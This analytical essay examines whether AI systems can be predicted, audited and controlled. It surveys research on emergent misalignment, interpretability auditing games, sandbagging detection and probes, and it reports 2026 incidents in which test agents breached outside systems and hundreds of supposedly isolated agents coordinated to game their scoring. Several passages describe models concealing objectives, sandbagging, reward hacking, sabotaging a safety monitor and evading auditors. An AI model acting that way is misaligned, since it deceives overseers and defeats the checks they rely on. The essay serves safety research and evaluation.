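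How often fine-tuned models give misaligned answers varies widely with the model, the data and the questions. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% after fine-tuning on medical, financial and sports material, each based on 1,344 answers. In another team's experiment with insecure code, the rate was about 4%.

When the result came out, some people said it was obvious. The essay *on emergent misalignment* quotes Owain Evans, one of the researchers behind the result, replying that the team had surveyed other researchers before publishing, and that those researchers, who didn't know the results, did not expect them. Asking beforehand is the right way to find out, because almost anything looks predictable afterwards. The survey is evidence of what people expected in early 2025, but it can't establish that nobody could have predicted the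 result.

The failure was also easy to find once somebody asked the model a few general questions, and no one had to examine its internals. People missed it because they had no reason to ask a coding model about its philosophical views.

Even after researchers knew about emergent misalignment and had standard questions for detecting it, those questions could miss it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat. With up to 90% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, so mixing in ordinary chat appeared to prevent the misalignment. The researchers then asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, as in a piece of code. At 90% insecure code, the rate rose to 25%. For the newer GPT-4.1, the corresponding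 rates were at most 2.1% without the instruction and 43.3% with it.

In another of their experiments, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the researchers told it they were bored on a fishing trip, rather than a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

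They also re-examined the educational comparison, in which a model is fine-tuned on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. GPT-4.1 fine-tuned this way passed the standard questions but became misaligned when the prompt mentioned an educational purpose, which the original comparison had missed.

The standard questions accurately measured how these models respond to those questions, but the results were wrong by a factor of more than sixty as a forecast of how GPT-4o would respond to a request formatted like code.

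### Would an explanation have predicted it?

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) later looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They first showed that the effect extends beyond code, since fine-tuning on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance or several other subjects also made the model broadly misaligned. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice.

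To see what had changed, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's intermediate states down into features, here about 2.1 million. They gave the model 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning and picked out the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. Then they turned these features up in the original model and down in the misaligned ones to see which affected the misbehaviour, and ended up with ten.

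One feature, named "toxic persona", had the strongest effect. In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

Their explanation is that a language model learns from its first round of training to imitate many kinds of people, including villains, because the text contains them. Fine-tuning on bad answers then strengthens whatever makes bad answers more likely, such as the imitation of villains, so the model shows villains' other habits as well as writing bad code.

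Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four models with public weights. They produced misalignment rates of up to 62% by turning up single features. They also searched a million web documents for text related to those features and found recurring stories about villainous characters and domination.

Somebody who had known all this in 2024 could probably have predicted that training a model on bad medical advice would spoil its behaviour elsewhere, since the same persona would make that advice more likely too. She would also have had an early warning. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples in different proportions and found that the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the data was bad. The model's misalignment score was still 0% at that point, and stayed there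 until bad examples made up 75% of the code data or 25% of the health data.

Later work on conditional misalignment suggests that the 5% reading was a correct warning, though a reader at the time could have taken it for a false alarm. Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained on a mixture with only 5% insecure code misbehave when asked to answer in Python strings. The two teams used different mixtures, so the comparison isn't exact, but in this case looking inside the model probably predicted the misbehavior better than the standard questions did.

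In 2024, however, nobody had the explanation, and Wang and colleagues found it by starting from the misbehaviour. They chose their features using questions known to provoke misaligned answers. They acknowledge this, and repeated the first step using only the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona feature and three related to sarcasm were still among the 100 that had changed most. The toxic persona feature represents the speech of villains, so its becoming active in a model that is learning Python should make anybody suspicious. But they would have to notice it among 99 others, and the researchers don't know whether the second step, establishing which features cause harm, would work without knowing what harm to look for.

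The persona explanation may also be incomplete. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) describes fine-tuning on two data sets with no malicious content, one of aesthetic preferences and one of scatological ones. Misaligned answers made up 5.9% and 4.5% of the coherent ones, about the same share as other researchers had found after fine-tuning on insecure code. The persona explanation can perhaps account for the scatological result, but it is hard to see how anyone would have used it to predict the aesthetic one.

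Researchers can also use a model's internals for prediction without explaining them. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's internal activity as it read each test question, before any fine-tuning. From these recordings they could predict, to some extent, how well aligned its answers would be after fine-tuning. A forecaster could use such predictions without knowing why one question is riskier than another.

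### Prediction without explanation

People often predict things they can't explain in detail. An insurer can estimate how many of its customers will crash next year without knowing why any one of them will. Yampolskiy grants that statistical prediction can beat guessing. He also cites the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, who found that some processes are predictable at a coarser level even though nobody can calculate them in detail without running every step.

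The best-known predictions of this kind in AI are scaling laws. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI found that a language model's average error in predicting the next token falls along a smooth curve as developers increase the computing power used to train it. In simple form,

$$L(C) \approx \left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $L$ is the error, $C$ is the computing power, and $C_0$ and $\alpha$ are constants that developers estimate from smaller models. They can then forecast the error of a much larger model before they train it, without explaining any of the models. But $L$ is an average over an enormous amount of text. A model could follow the curve exactly and still give terrible answers to people on fishing trips.

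*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) comes much closer to forecasting failures. Testers normally record only whether a model's answer to each query was harmful. That record can miss rare failures, because a model that refused a request in testing might still comply once in 10,000 attempts. The researchers instead estimate the probability that each query produces a harmful answer, which they call its elicitation probability. Most of the danger usually comes from the few queries where this probability is highest.

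These highest values grow in a regular way as the number of queries rises. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the riskiest of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of $10^{-8}$ and the riskiest of 1,000 has one of $10^{-4}$. The exponent has halved. If it halves again with each tenfold increase, the riskiest of 10,000 queries will have a probability of $10^{-2}$, and the riskiest of 100,000 will produce the harmful answer one time in ten. A developer who had seen no failures in 1,000 queries could therefore foresee harmful answers as the number of queries grew.

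To make an actual forecast, they convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score,

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p).$$

For the highest scores, the graph of $\log S(\psi)$ against $\psi$ is roughly a straight line, where $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries that score above $\psi$. The line is fitted to the ten riskiest queries in the test and extended to higher scores.

Forecasts about misuse that used 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Of all the forecasts of the single riskiest misuse query, 72% were that accurate and 34% were too low. The method also worked for multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist a shutdown, though its answers may not match what it would do. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) likewise used estimates from 30% of a set of 7,725 queries to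 forecast the risk in the other 70%, with good results.

This is strong evidence against a crude version of step 2. Jones and colleagues used tests that the models had passed to predict failures that had not yet occurred, even though nobody can explain these models. A factor of ten is a wide margin of error, but such predictions are often accurate enough to decide whether a release is sensible.

Like the rule of three, the forecasts are weakened by the assumption that queries in use come from the same source as queries in the test. Jones and colleagues don't study what happens when users change their habits or attackers adapt. Their simulated deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests, while real models answer billions of queries a day. The method also requires researchers to choose which behaviour to count, so no one could have used it in 2024 to forecast emergent misalignment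 without first thinking of it. Jones and colleagues chose instructions for making dangerous substances, and a few kinds of misaligned action, because people already worried about them.

So step 2 holds for failure modes (particular ways a system can go wrong) that nobody has thought of. Once someone has thought of a failure mode, people can often estimate its frequency without being able to explain the system. An explanation is useful mainly for finding new failure modes, but people have also found them through imagination, experience with earlier models and luck.

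### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, several AI agents broke into outside systems while taking cybersecurity tests. Anthropic disclosed in July that three of its models had breached three real organisations, in incidents going back to April. OpenAI reported in August that a large group of its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in July.

Anthropic's tests were misconfigured, an ordinary engineering error that people who know nothing about neural networks could have found by checking the set-up. It isn't very surprising that a model instructed to attack a practice target attacks a real one within reach. The model may even have mistaken the real systems for part of the exercise. A second person checking the network settings would have helped more than a better explanation of the model.

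The OpenAI incident also began with a failure of containment, but the set-up explains less of what followed. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, investigated the incident and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the main aim was to learn how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

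Part of this was foreseeable. Researchers have known for years that systems trained to score well find unintended ways to do so, so any list of failure modes should include an agent that tries to game its own scoring. Fewer lists would probably have included hundreds of agents acting together when they were supposed to be isolated.

Tests of single agents would not have revealed this failure. The rule of three assumes that runs are independent, so 10,000 clean runs by agents working alone give no upper bound on how often 1,200 agents will fail once they can exchange messages. Even a full explanation of the underlying model might not have been enough to foresee the failure, because the agents' behaviour also depended on what they told one another.

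## Do tools that look inside a model help people find and fix its faults?

If explanations are mainly useful for finding failure modes that nobody has thought of, auditors who can look inside a model should find more faults than auditors who can only talk to it. Researchers test this with auditing games, in which one group plants a fault in a model and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is.

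A tool that is good at detecting faults in a model may be no help in explaining or removing them. Similarly, a doctor can detect a fever, explain it or bring it down, and can often do one of these without the others. For example, aspirin can lower a fever even when nobody knows its cause.

### Hunting for a planted fault

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known auditing game. They trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it from anyone who asked. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means doing whatever scores well in training rather than what the developers wanted. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026).

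That is encouraging, but four teams are too few to show which tools helped. The same people also can't play again, because they now know the answer.

Anthropic therefore replaced the human auditors with AI agents, which can start afresh as often as researchers like. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that can chat with a model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In one run, the interpretability tools led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, which the agent then checked and confirmed.

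A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on their first ideas, but the success rate rose to 42% when Anthropic ran many in parallel and pooled their findings. Anthropic reports that the interpretability tools and the search of the training data were both key to success, so it is hard to give interpretability all the credit. Being able to search the data that taught a model its objective is a large advantage, which an outside auditor usually won't have.

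Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, took that advantage away. Their tool consists of two networks, which both start as copies of the model under study. The first turns one of the model's internal states, a list of numbers $h$, into a short text $z$. The second tries to recover the numbers from the text alone. Training rewards the pair for keeping the average error

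$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h}(z) \rVert^2$$

small, where $\hat{h}(z)$ is the second network's reconstruction. A text that allows a good reconstruction must contain much of the information in the original state. The finished tools recover 60% to 80% of the variation in the states, so the text still leaves a good deal out.

Agents with this tool were better than agents without it at finding the root cause of the misbehaviour in Marks's model, and they could do so without the training data. This is probably the best evidence so far that looking inside a model helps people find a concealed fault, though it comes from a single model.

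### Fifty-six models instead of one

A game with one model may happen to suit one kind of tool, so Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a model with public weights, and gave each version one of 14 hidden behaviours. The behaviours included subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The team then trained all of them not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

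An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could name ten suspected behaviours at the end, and it succeeded if one of them was right.

The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. The three best tools all worked without looking inside the target model. In the best one, a second model wrote varied text openings, and the target continued them as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. This raised the success rate to 58.0%.

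Tools that read or changed the model's internals did worse. On the easiest group of models, those that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points.

Extra information can make an auditor worse, because following up a tool's output takes effort that the auditor could have spent on something else, and some output is misleading. One tool pushed the model's internal state in a direction associated with honesty. The model then often reported faults it didn't have, the auditing agent investigated them, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%.

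An agent can fail to use a tool's output even when that output is good. One of the models cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. A sparse autoencoder found active features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was an excellent clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. A human programmer might well have done better, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect this gap to narrow as agents improve.

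The sparse autoencoder did help with a model whose answers were sceptical of AI regulation. The agent found this behaviour in one of 16 runs without the tool and in eight with it. However, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the same model when it used a tool that worked from the outside.

No tool of either kind raised the agent's success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points on the models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession. This is the most worrying result, because these models are arguably closest to what people fear most, a capable model that hides its faults well.

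### When a model gives itself away

How much an auditor gains from looking inside a model depends on how much the model would have revealed anyway. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by training 720 copies of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, to make yes-or-no decisions about forms with ten entries. Each copy followed a secret rule. In the paper's example, a model violates a safety policy only when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.

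One third of the copies learned to explain their real rule. Another third had no training in explanation, and the rest learned to give a false explanation based on entries that didn't matter. An auditing program received ten decisions by each copy and predicted others. The table gives the percentage it predicted correctly.

| What the auditor had | Model explains truthfully | Model has no training in explanation | Model explains falsely |
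|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Ten decisions and the model's explanation | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
| Ten decisions and the best interpretability tool | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |

Asking the model works best if it is truthful. When the model lies, asking it leaves the auditor slightly worse off, but the best tool still helps, as one would hope from interpretability. However, a gain of about four points is small for full access to a model's internals, especially when the rules are so simple.

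The successful tools are based on gradients, which measure how sensitive the decision is to each entry on the form. The simplest version gives entry $i$ the score

$$s_i = \sum_{t \in i} \left\lVert \frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial e_t} \right\rVert,$$

where $\Delta$ is the model's preference for "yes" over "no" and $e_t$ is the list of numbers that represents token $t$ of the entry. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues looked into why and found that most of the unsuccessful tools picked up which entries were on the form, rather than which ones the decision depended on.

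The gradient tools were much better at identifying the entries that mattered than the prediction scores suggest. When models had no training in explanation, the best tool scored 16.8 points higher than the ten decisions alone on a standard 0-to-100 measure of this ability. It is important for an auditor to know that a model behaves differently when logging is off, even if she can't state the rest of the rule.

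*Pando* also suggests caution about *AuditBench*, because methods that only prompt a model will look good if the model partly reveals its planted fault. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.79 between how readily models state a planted bias and how often an auditor found it without looking inside them. A model that doesn't reveal its fault would be a fairer test of interpretability, though a harder one for all methods.

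### Faults that nobody planted

Faults in real models aren't planted, so researchers have no known answers to check their findings against. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, dealt with this by searching ordinary conversations for odd behaviour and then editing the prompts to find out what caused it.

Gemma 3 27B had to explain a script containing a function that took two numbers, `max` and `min`, and returned a random whole number. Given 10 and 2, the function returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 attempts, usually answering 2 to 9 because it relied on the parameter names. When an investigating agent renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, the error occurred only once in 30 attempts, so the original names had caused the problem.

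The researchers collected thousands of such cases and used them to test three interpretability tools that had done well in auditing games. A second agent read a conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated whether the edit would change the behaviour. In some runs it could consult one of the tools. None of the tools improved its predictions. Replacing the agent with one from another company didn't help, and neither did a night of automated attempts to get better results from the tools.

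Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted fault is easier to find because it leaves something out of place. If a model has learned to hide a secret word, an auditor can look for an active concept that appears nowhere in the conversation. In Gemma's case nothing was out of place, since the parameter names and the wrong range were both in plain view. The auditor needed to know that one caused the other. Such a link appeared in the natural language autoencoder's text descriptions in only 0.6% of the cases where an edit changed the behaviour.

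This casts some doubt on the successes with planted faults, but the test also left out a lot. The agents could read the model's internal states but not change them, because changing them would have come close to running the experiment whose result they had to predict. Editing the prompt could also remove the cause of every behaviour in the test, so nobody needed to look inside the model. Interpretability would be more valuable for causes that are hard to edit out, such as the model treating the conversation as a possible test without saying so. Still, the tools' failure in the easier cases isn't reassuring.

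The experiment also shows that people can explain some errors without looking inside the model. Changing the input and watching the output showed that the parameter names caused the error, which is an accurate explanation that anyone can follow. It doesn't describe the model's computation, but a programmer doesn't need to know that to avoid the error.

### Alarms that nobody has to understand

A probe is a simple detector that researchers train on a model's internal states. They collect examples with and without the property they care about, such as deception, and fit a weight for each number in the state. For a new state $h$, the probe computes

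$$w \cdot h + b$$

and raises an alarm if the result is above some threshold. It looks inside the model but explains nothing.

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind found that simple probes were better than detectors built on sparse autoencoders at spotting harmful intent in users' messages. This surprised people who had hoped that breaking a model's internal state down into meaningful features would make such work easier. A likely reason is that the breakdown loses information that a probe on the original numbers can still use. The result counts against sparse autoencoders as a way of explaining models, but it supports looking inside them, since the simple probes also read the model's internal state.

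Probes also worked well on the model that wrote secure code in 2023 and insecure code in 2024. Barez and colleagues report that the probes scored above 0.99 at detecting whether a prompt had set off the trigger, where guessing scores 0.5. So people could detect the bad behaviour almost perfectly, even though they couldn't train it away.

A determined opponent makes detection much harder. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models. Two were sandbagging (hiding their abilities in a test) by imitating a weaker model. The other three did their best on the tests, but the red team gave them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors.

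The auditors, the blue team, had 160 person-hours to work out which of the five models were sandbagging. They classified only one correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and accusing all three innocent models. The errors came largely from methods that relied on reading answers and trying different prompts, because the odd habits looked suspicious. A deception probe correctly flagged one sandbagger, but the double negatives also triggered it. In a second phase, the auditors could train the models and classified two of the five correctly, slightly fewer than the average from tossing a coin.

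Taylor and colleagues conclude that probes did significantly better than methods that don't look inside the model, though the auditors had trouble knowing when to trust the probes' results. With one blue team and so few models, the game can't give a reliable error rate.

Even a very accurate probe can raise more false alarms than correct ones when bad conversations are rare. Suppose a probe catches 99% of bad conversations and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. If one conversation in 10,000 is bad, the probe will raise 99 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones in a million conversations. It is still useful for choosing which conversations to read, but a developer who blocked every flagged conversation would mostly block innocent users.

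### Changing a behaviour

In the same game, the auditors restored every sandbagging model to full performance by training it on a single correct answer to a test question. But this training sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers give models this training whether or not anyone suspects them of sandbagging. Developers don't have to know which models are sandbagging or how. The method might work less well on a model that sandbags without having been trained to, since the red team had trained the models in this study to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. The training also requires correct answers of the same kind as those in the test.

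Explanations can also fail to help people repair a model. Causal tracing is a technique for finding the layers of a network that seem to store a fact, such as which city a landmark is in. In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues found that its results were almost no help in choosing which layers to edit to change a fact. Edits could work well even in layers where the fact didn't seem to be stored.

Barez and colleagues describe a wider problem that may partly explain this. An analysis can correctly identify one internal route to a behaviour and miss others, so the behaviour continues when the known route is blocked. Changing a different part of the network may stop it without explaining how it arose.

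AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, compared several ways of making a model bring a chosen concept into its answers, including steering, which adds a direction to the model's internal states. Prompting, or just asking the model, worked better than any of the interpretability methods. It also takes fewer resources. But prompting works because the model cooperates, and developers can't count on that if a model conceals its aims.

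Changing a model's internal state sometimes changes its behaviour as intended. The OpenAI researchers who found the "toxic persona" feature suppressed a model's misalignment by turning the feature down, so the same tool served to detect, explain and change the behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had mixed results when they repeated the rhyming experiment on Claude Opus 4.6. They took the text description of the model's plan to rhyme with "rabbit", rewrote it to be about a mouse, converted the difference back into numbers and added it to the model's state. This worked about half the time. One failed attempt ended in "a mouse in the house of a cat", or something close to it, so the edit seems to have left the model with an incoherent plan.

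### What developers have used it for

Anthropic has used natural language autoencoders to audit models before release. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, an early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model persistently represented the user's first language as Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in their original languages.

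That is about as useful as interpretability can be, because it connects a strange behaviour to a cause that developers can remove. But Karvonen and colleagues re-examined four published cases of this kind and found that Claude Opus could guess the cause in each from a description of the behaviour alone. The original researchers would still have had to check the guess against the training data. The tool may have saved them time, but a good investigator could probably have thought of anything it revealed in these cases.

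It may be more useful for finding out whether a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of this in Opus 4.6. During the audit of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, they also found unspoken reasoning about how a grader would score it.

Nobody knows what the model actually suspected, so the researchers couldn't check these readings directly. They checked whether the readings changed in the expected direction. Signs of suspicion were more common in test conversations than in real ones, and became rarer when the researchers made the tests more realistic. This supports using the tool as a rough gauge, but its individual descriptions are less trustworthy because they are sometimes plainly wrong about the text the model has just read. The researchers therefore look for themes that recur across neighbouring words.

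Developers publish system cards describing a new model's abilities and risks. Karvonen and colleagues note that in the cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5, the developer uses interpretability for questions that have no known answer, and mostly hedges about how far to trust the results. A developer can reasonably use such evidence to decide what to investigate next, but it would be a weak basis for declaring a model safe.

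Auditing a model still mostly means watching what it does. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's own auditing procedure on three models that they had trained to sabotage the company and two that they hadn't. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 conversations, and a human researcher, who then had two hours to judge the models, got all five right. One saboteur, asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, had responded by deleting the patterns the monitor was supposed to look for.

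The automated auditor alone would have caught only one of the three models, because its summaries missed the damning examples among thousands of conversations. A person found those examples by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for worrying behaviour. But no one had trained these models to hide their sabotage. The UK auditors did far worse with similar methods on models built to deceive them, so the case for looking inside models depends heavily on how well future ones might conceal their faults.

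### How reliable could it become?

In April 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that interpretability is urgent. He thought it unacceptable for humanity not to understand how powerful AI systems work, and he saw a race between understanding models and making them more capable. He wanted interpretability to reliably detect most of a model's problems by 2027.

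Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued a few weeks later that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI. He didn't expect methods that don't look inside the model to be highly reliable either, and he still recommended using interpretability as one layer of protection among several.

Amodei and Nanda both want more interpretability research and think it can catch real problems. They disagree about whether anyone should plan on it becoming reliable. So far the evidence favours Nanda. The tools of 2026 are better than those of 2025, but they still miss many planted faults, add little or nothing in some careful comparisons, and can mislead the people who use them. Amodei's deadline hasn't passed, though, and a much better tool could quickly change this assessment.

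The uses for which people most need to look inside a model are also the hardest. Barez and colleagues think analysis of a model's internal mechanisms is most necessary for finding intentions that don't show in its outputs, for verifying that it lacks some capability, and for guarantees that must hold beyond the inputs anyone has tested. They consider less demanding methods sufficient for ordinary screening. Each of the difficult uses requires an auditor to conclude something from not finding a fault, and an auditor who only partly understands the model can be falsely confident in that conclusion.

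Take an auditor who initially gives a model a 10% chance of having a concealed fault. Her tool finds half of such faults and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance that the model has a fault is still

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.5}{0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9} \approx 5.3\%.$$

If she wrongly believes that the tool finds 95% of concealed faults, she will put the chance at about 0.55%, roughly a tenth of the true figure. Auditing games are valuable partly because they let her estimate how much her tool misses. But she can only measure this on faults that somebody knew how to plant.

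## Can people control a system they cannot explain?

An auditor who can explain only part of a model may still be able to control it. A thermostat keeps a room at about 20 degrees even though its owner can't predict when a guest will open a window. This looks like a counterexample to step 3, the claim that people cannot fully control what they cannot predict.

Yampolskiy cites several results from control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and other changing systems, as evidence that nobody can control a superintelligence. He adds that a solution to the control problem would imply that established results are wrong. But the control theory results also apply to thermostats and airliners, which people control well enough, so whether they support his conclusion depends on exactly what they prove.

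### What control theory proves

A system is *controllable* if control signals can move it into any of its possible states. It is *observable* if someone who sees only its outputs can work out its internal state.

Suppose one dial heats two identical rooms equally, and one thermometer shows their average temperature. The dial can't make one room warmer than the other, so the pair of rooms is not controllable. The thermometer reads 20 degrees whether both rooms are at 20 or one is at 10 and the other at 30, so the pair is not observable either. This may not be a problem for the owner, because a warm room loses heat faster than a cool one and any difference between them fades by itself. If the difference grew instead, no setting of the dial could stop it, and the average might look normal until it was too late.

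Controllability in the technical sense means being able to put a system into every state it could be in, which is more than safety requires. An uncontrollable system is dangerous only if the part that nobody can steer moves into a harmful state.

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who helped to found cybernetics, proved a different kind of limit, the law of requisite variety. A regulator answers each disturbance with one of its responses, and the two together determine the outcome. If, under any single response, different disturbances always lead to different outcomes, then

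$$\text{number of outcomes} \;\ge\; \frac{\text{number of disturbances}}{\text{number of responses}}.$$

A regulator with three responses to twelve disturbances will allow at least four different outcomes, so it can't always produce the intended one.

Because of the condition at the start, the law requires only that a controller have enough responses for the disturbances that need different treatment. The controller doesn't have to be as complicated as the system. Switching off the power, for example, is a single response that turns the machine off in a thousand different malfunctions.

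Yampolskiy applies the law to the AI itself. He argues that a superintelligence faces nearly infinite possibilities, so it would need a huge variety of responses to act safely, and nobody could limit its creative outputs without destroying that variety. This doesn't follow, because a limit can leave plenty of variety. A chess program that never makes an illegal move can still play more games than anyone could count, and a chemist who refuses to make nerve gas can still make many other things.

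Ashby did not think that regulators need complete knowledge. According to Psych Safety's summary of his 1956 book, *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, he discussed the "very large system", which is too big for anyone to specify fully and which people must regulate without ever knowing it completely.

### The good regulator theorem

Yampolskiy relies more on a later theorem, which he cites as proof that every effective regulator must be a model of the system it regulates. He reasons that people can't control a superintelligence because they can't model one.

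Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, start with a system that is in each of its states $s$ with some fixed probability. The regulator answers with a response $r$, and $s$ and $r$ together determine an outcome $z$. They call the regulator optimal if the outcomes vary as little as possible, which they measure by the entropy

$$H(Z) = -\sum_k p(z_k) \log p(z_k).$$

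Suppose that an optimal regulator sometimes answers the same state with two responses that lead to different outcomes. It could then choose the response with the commoner outcome more often, and the outcomes would vary less, so it wasn't optimal after all. All its responses to a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it loses nothing by sticking to one of them. The simplest optimal regulator is thus a fixed rule

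$$h: S \to R$$

that assigns one response to each state.

Conant and Ashby call a regulator that follows such a rule a model of the system. By this standard, a woman who opens her umbrella when it rains and closes it when the rain stops is a model of the weather, even if she knows nothing about clouds. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* gives the example of a thermostat that measures random changes in the outside temperature. The thermostat needs a heater setting for each reading, but it doesn't need an explanation of why the temperature changes.

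The definition of success is also odd. Entropy is lowest when the outcome is always the same, whether or not anyone wants that outcome, so by this definition a thermostat that keeps a house at a steady 50 degrees regulates it perfectly.

Conant and Ashby are fairly open that their title claims more than their theorem proves. They say a regulator that is not a model can be just as successful, but only if it is unnecessarily complicated. They also concede that "model" and "isomorphism" have so many definitions that adjusting them could seemingly make almost any claim true, including their title.

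Later readers were more critical of the theorem. One, in a review beneath *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, a 2021 post by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, noted that Conant and Ashby's paper had 1,317 citations and asked where a good proof was. According to Wentworth, Conant and Ashby prove only that an optimal regulator without unnecessary noise is *equivalent* to one that first reconstructs the system's state and then acts on it, so the regulator itself doesn't have to reconstruct anything internally. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) objects that the theorem relies on premises that are highly unlikely to hold in the real world. In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani argues that the theorem's definition of a model covers systems that use no internal model, so the theorem isn't even evidence that regulators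 need one.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, agree that the original proof fails to establish its title, but they prove a replacement. They call an agent a good regulator if there is a set $R$ of combined states of agent and environment that are all acceptable, and from which the pair never leaves $R$. When the agent is in state $x$, an observer can credit it with the belief that the environment is in one of the states

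$$\psi(x) = \{\, y : (x, y) \in R \,\}.$$

Virgo and colleagues prove that the beliefs an observer can attribute to a good regulator change consistently as the regulator acts and receives information. The observer can therefore interpret every good regulator as having a model of its environment.

But the model may be trivial, which makes it less useful for Yampolskiy's purpose. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one state, so its "belief" is always that the door is somewhere acceptable and will stay there. They expect a detective to have a less trivial model, with beliefs that would change with every clue. They see no reason to conclude from their theorem that designers must always begin by building a model.

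If a doorstop counts as enough of a model of a door to satisfy the theorem, then the theorem can't show that people must be able to explain a superintelligence before they can control it. Even if the theorem required a real model, that model would only have to be in the regulator, which could be another machine that nobody understands.

### Information about what?

Yampolskiy also cites a result by the physicists Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd, who measured how much a controller gains by observing a system. If $I$ is the number of bits of information that the controller gathers, the reduction in the system's entropy satisfies

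$$\Delta H \le \Delta H_{\text{blind}} + I,$$

where $\Delta H_{\text{blind}}$ is the largest reduction possible without looking. Each bit gathered is worth at most one bit of extra order.

A dial that is equally likely to point to any of eight positions has three bits of uncertainty. A controller who can only turn the dial, and can't see it, leaves it as uncertain as before. If she learns one bit, which half it points to, she can turn it halfway round when necessary, so that it ends up in one of four positions rather than eight. With all three bits, she can put it exactly where she wants. But if the dial has a button that resets it to zero from any position, she can remove the uncertainty without seeing the dial.

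This limit matters for anyone who tries to supervise millions of conversations by sampling a few. However, the bits are information about the dial's current position, and a controller can have all of that information without knowing how the dial works.

### A controller that never learns how the system works

Let $x$ be the distance between where a system is and where its controller wants it, and let $u$ be how hard she pushes. The system follows

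$$x' = ax + u,$$

where $x'$ is the rate at which $x$ changes and $a$ is a number she doesn't know. If $a$ is positive, errors feed on themselves: at $a = 5$, an error that nobody corrects grows 148-fold in one unit of time. If $a$ is negative, errors shrink unaided. All she knows is that $a$ lies between $-5$ and $5$.

She decides always to push against the error with ten times its size, so $u = -10x$. Then

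$$x' = (a - 10)x, \qquad x(t) = x(0)\, e^{(a-10)t}.$$

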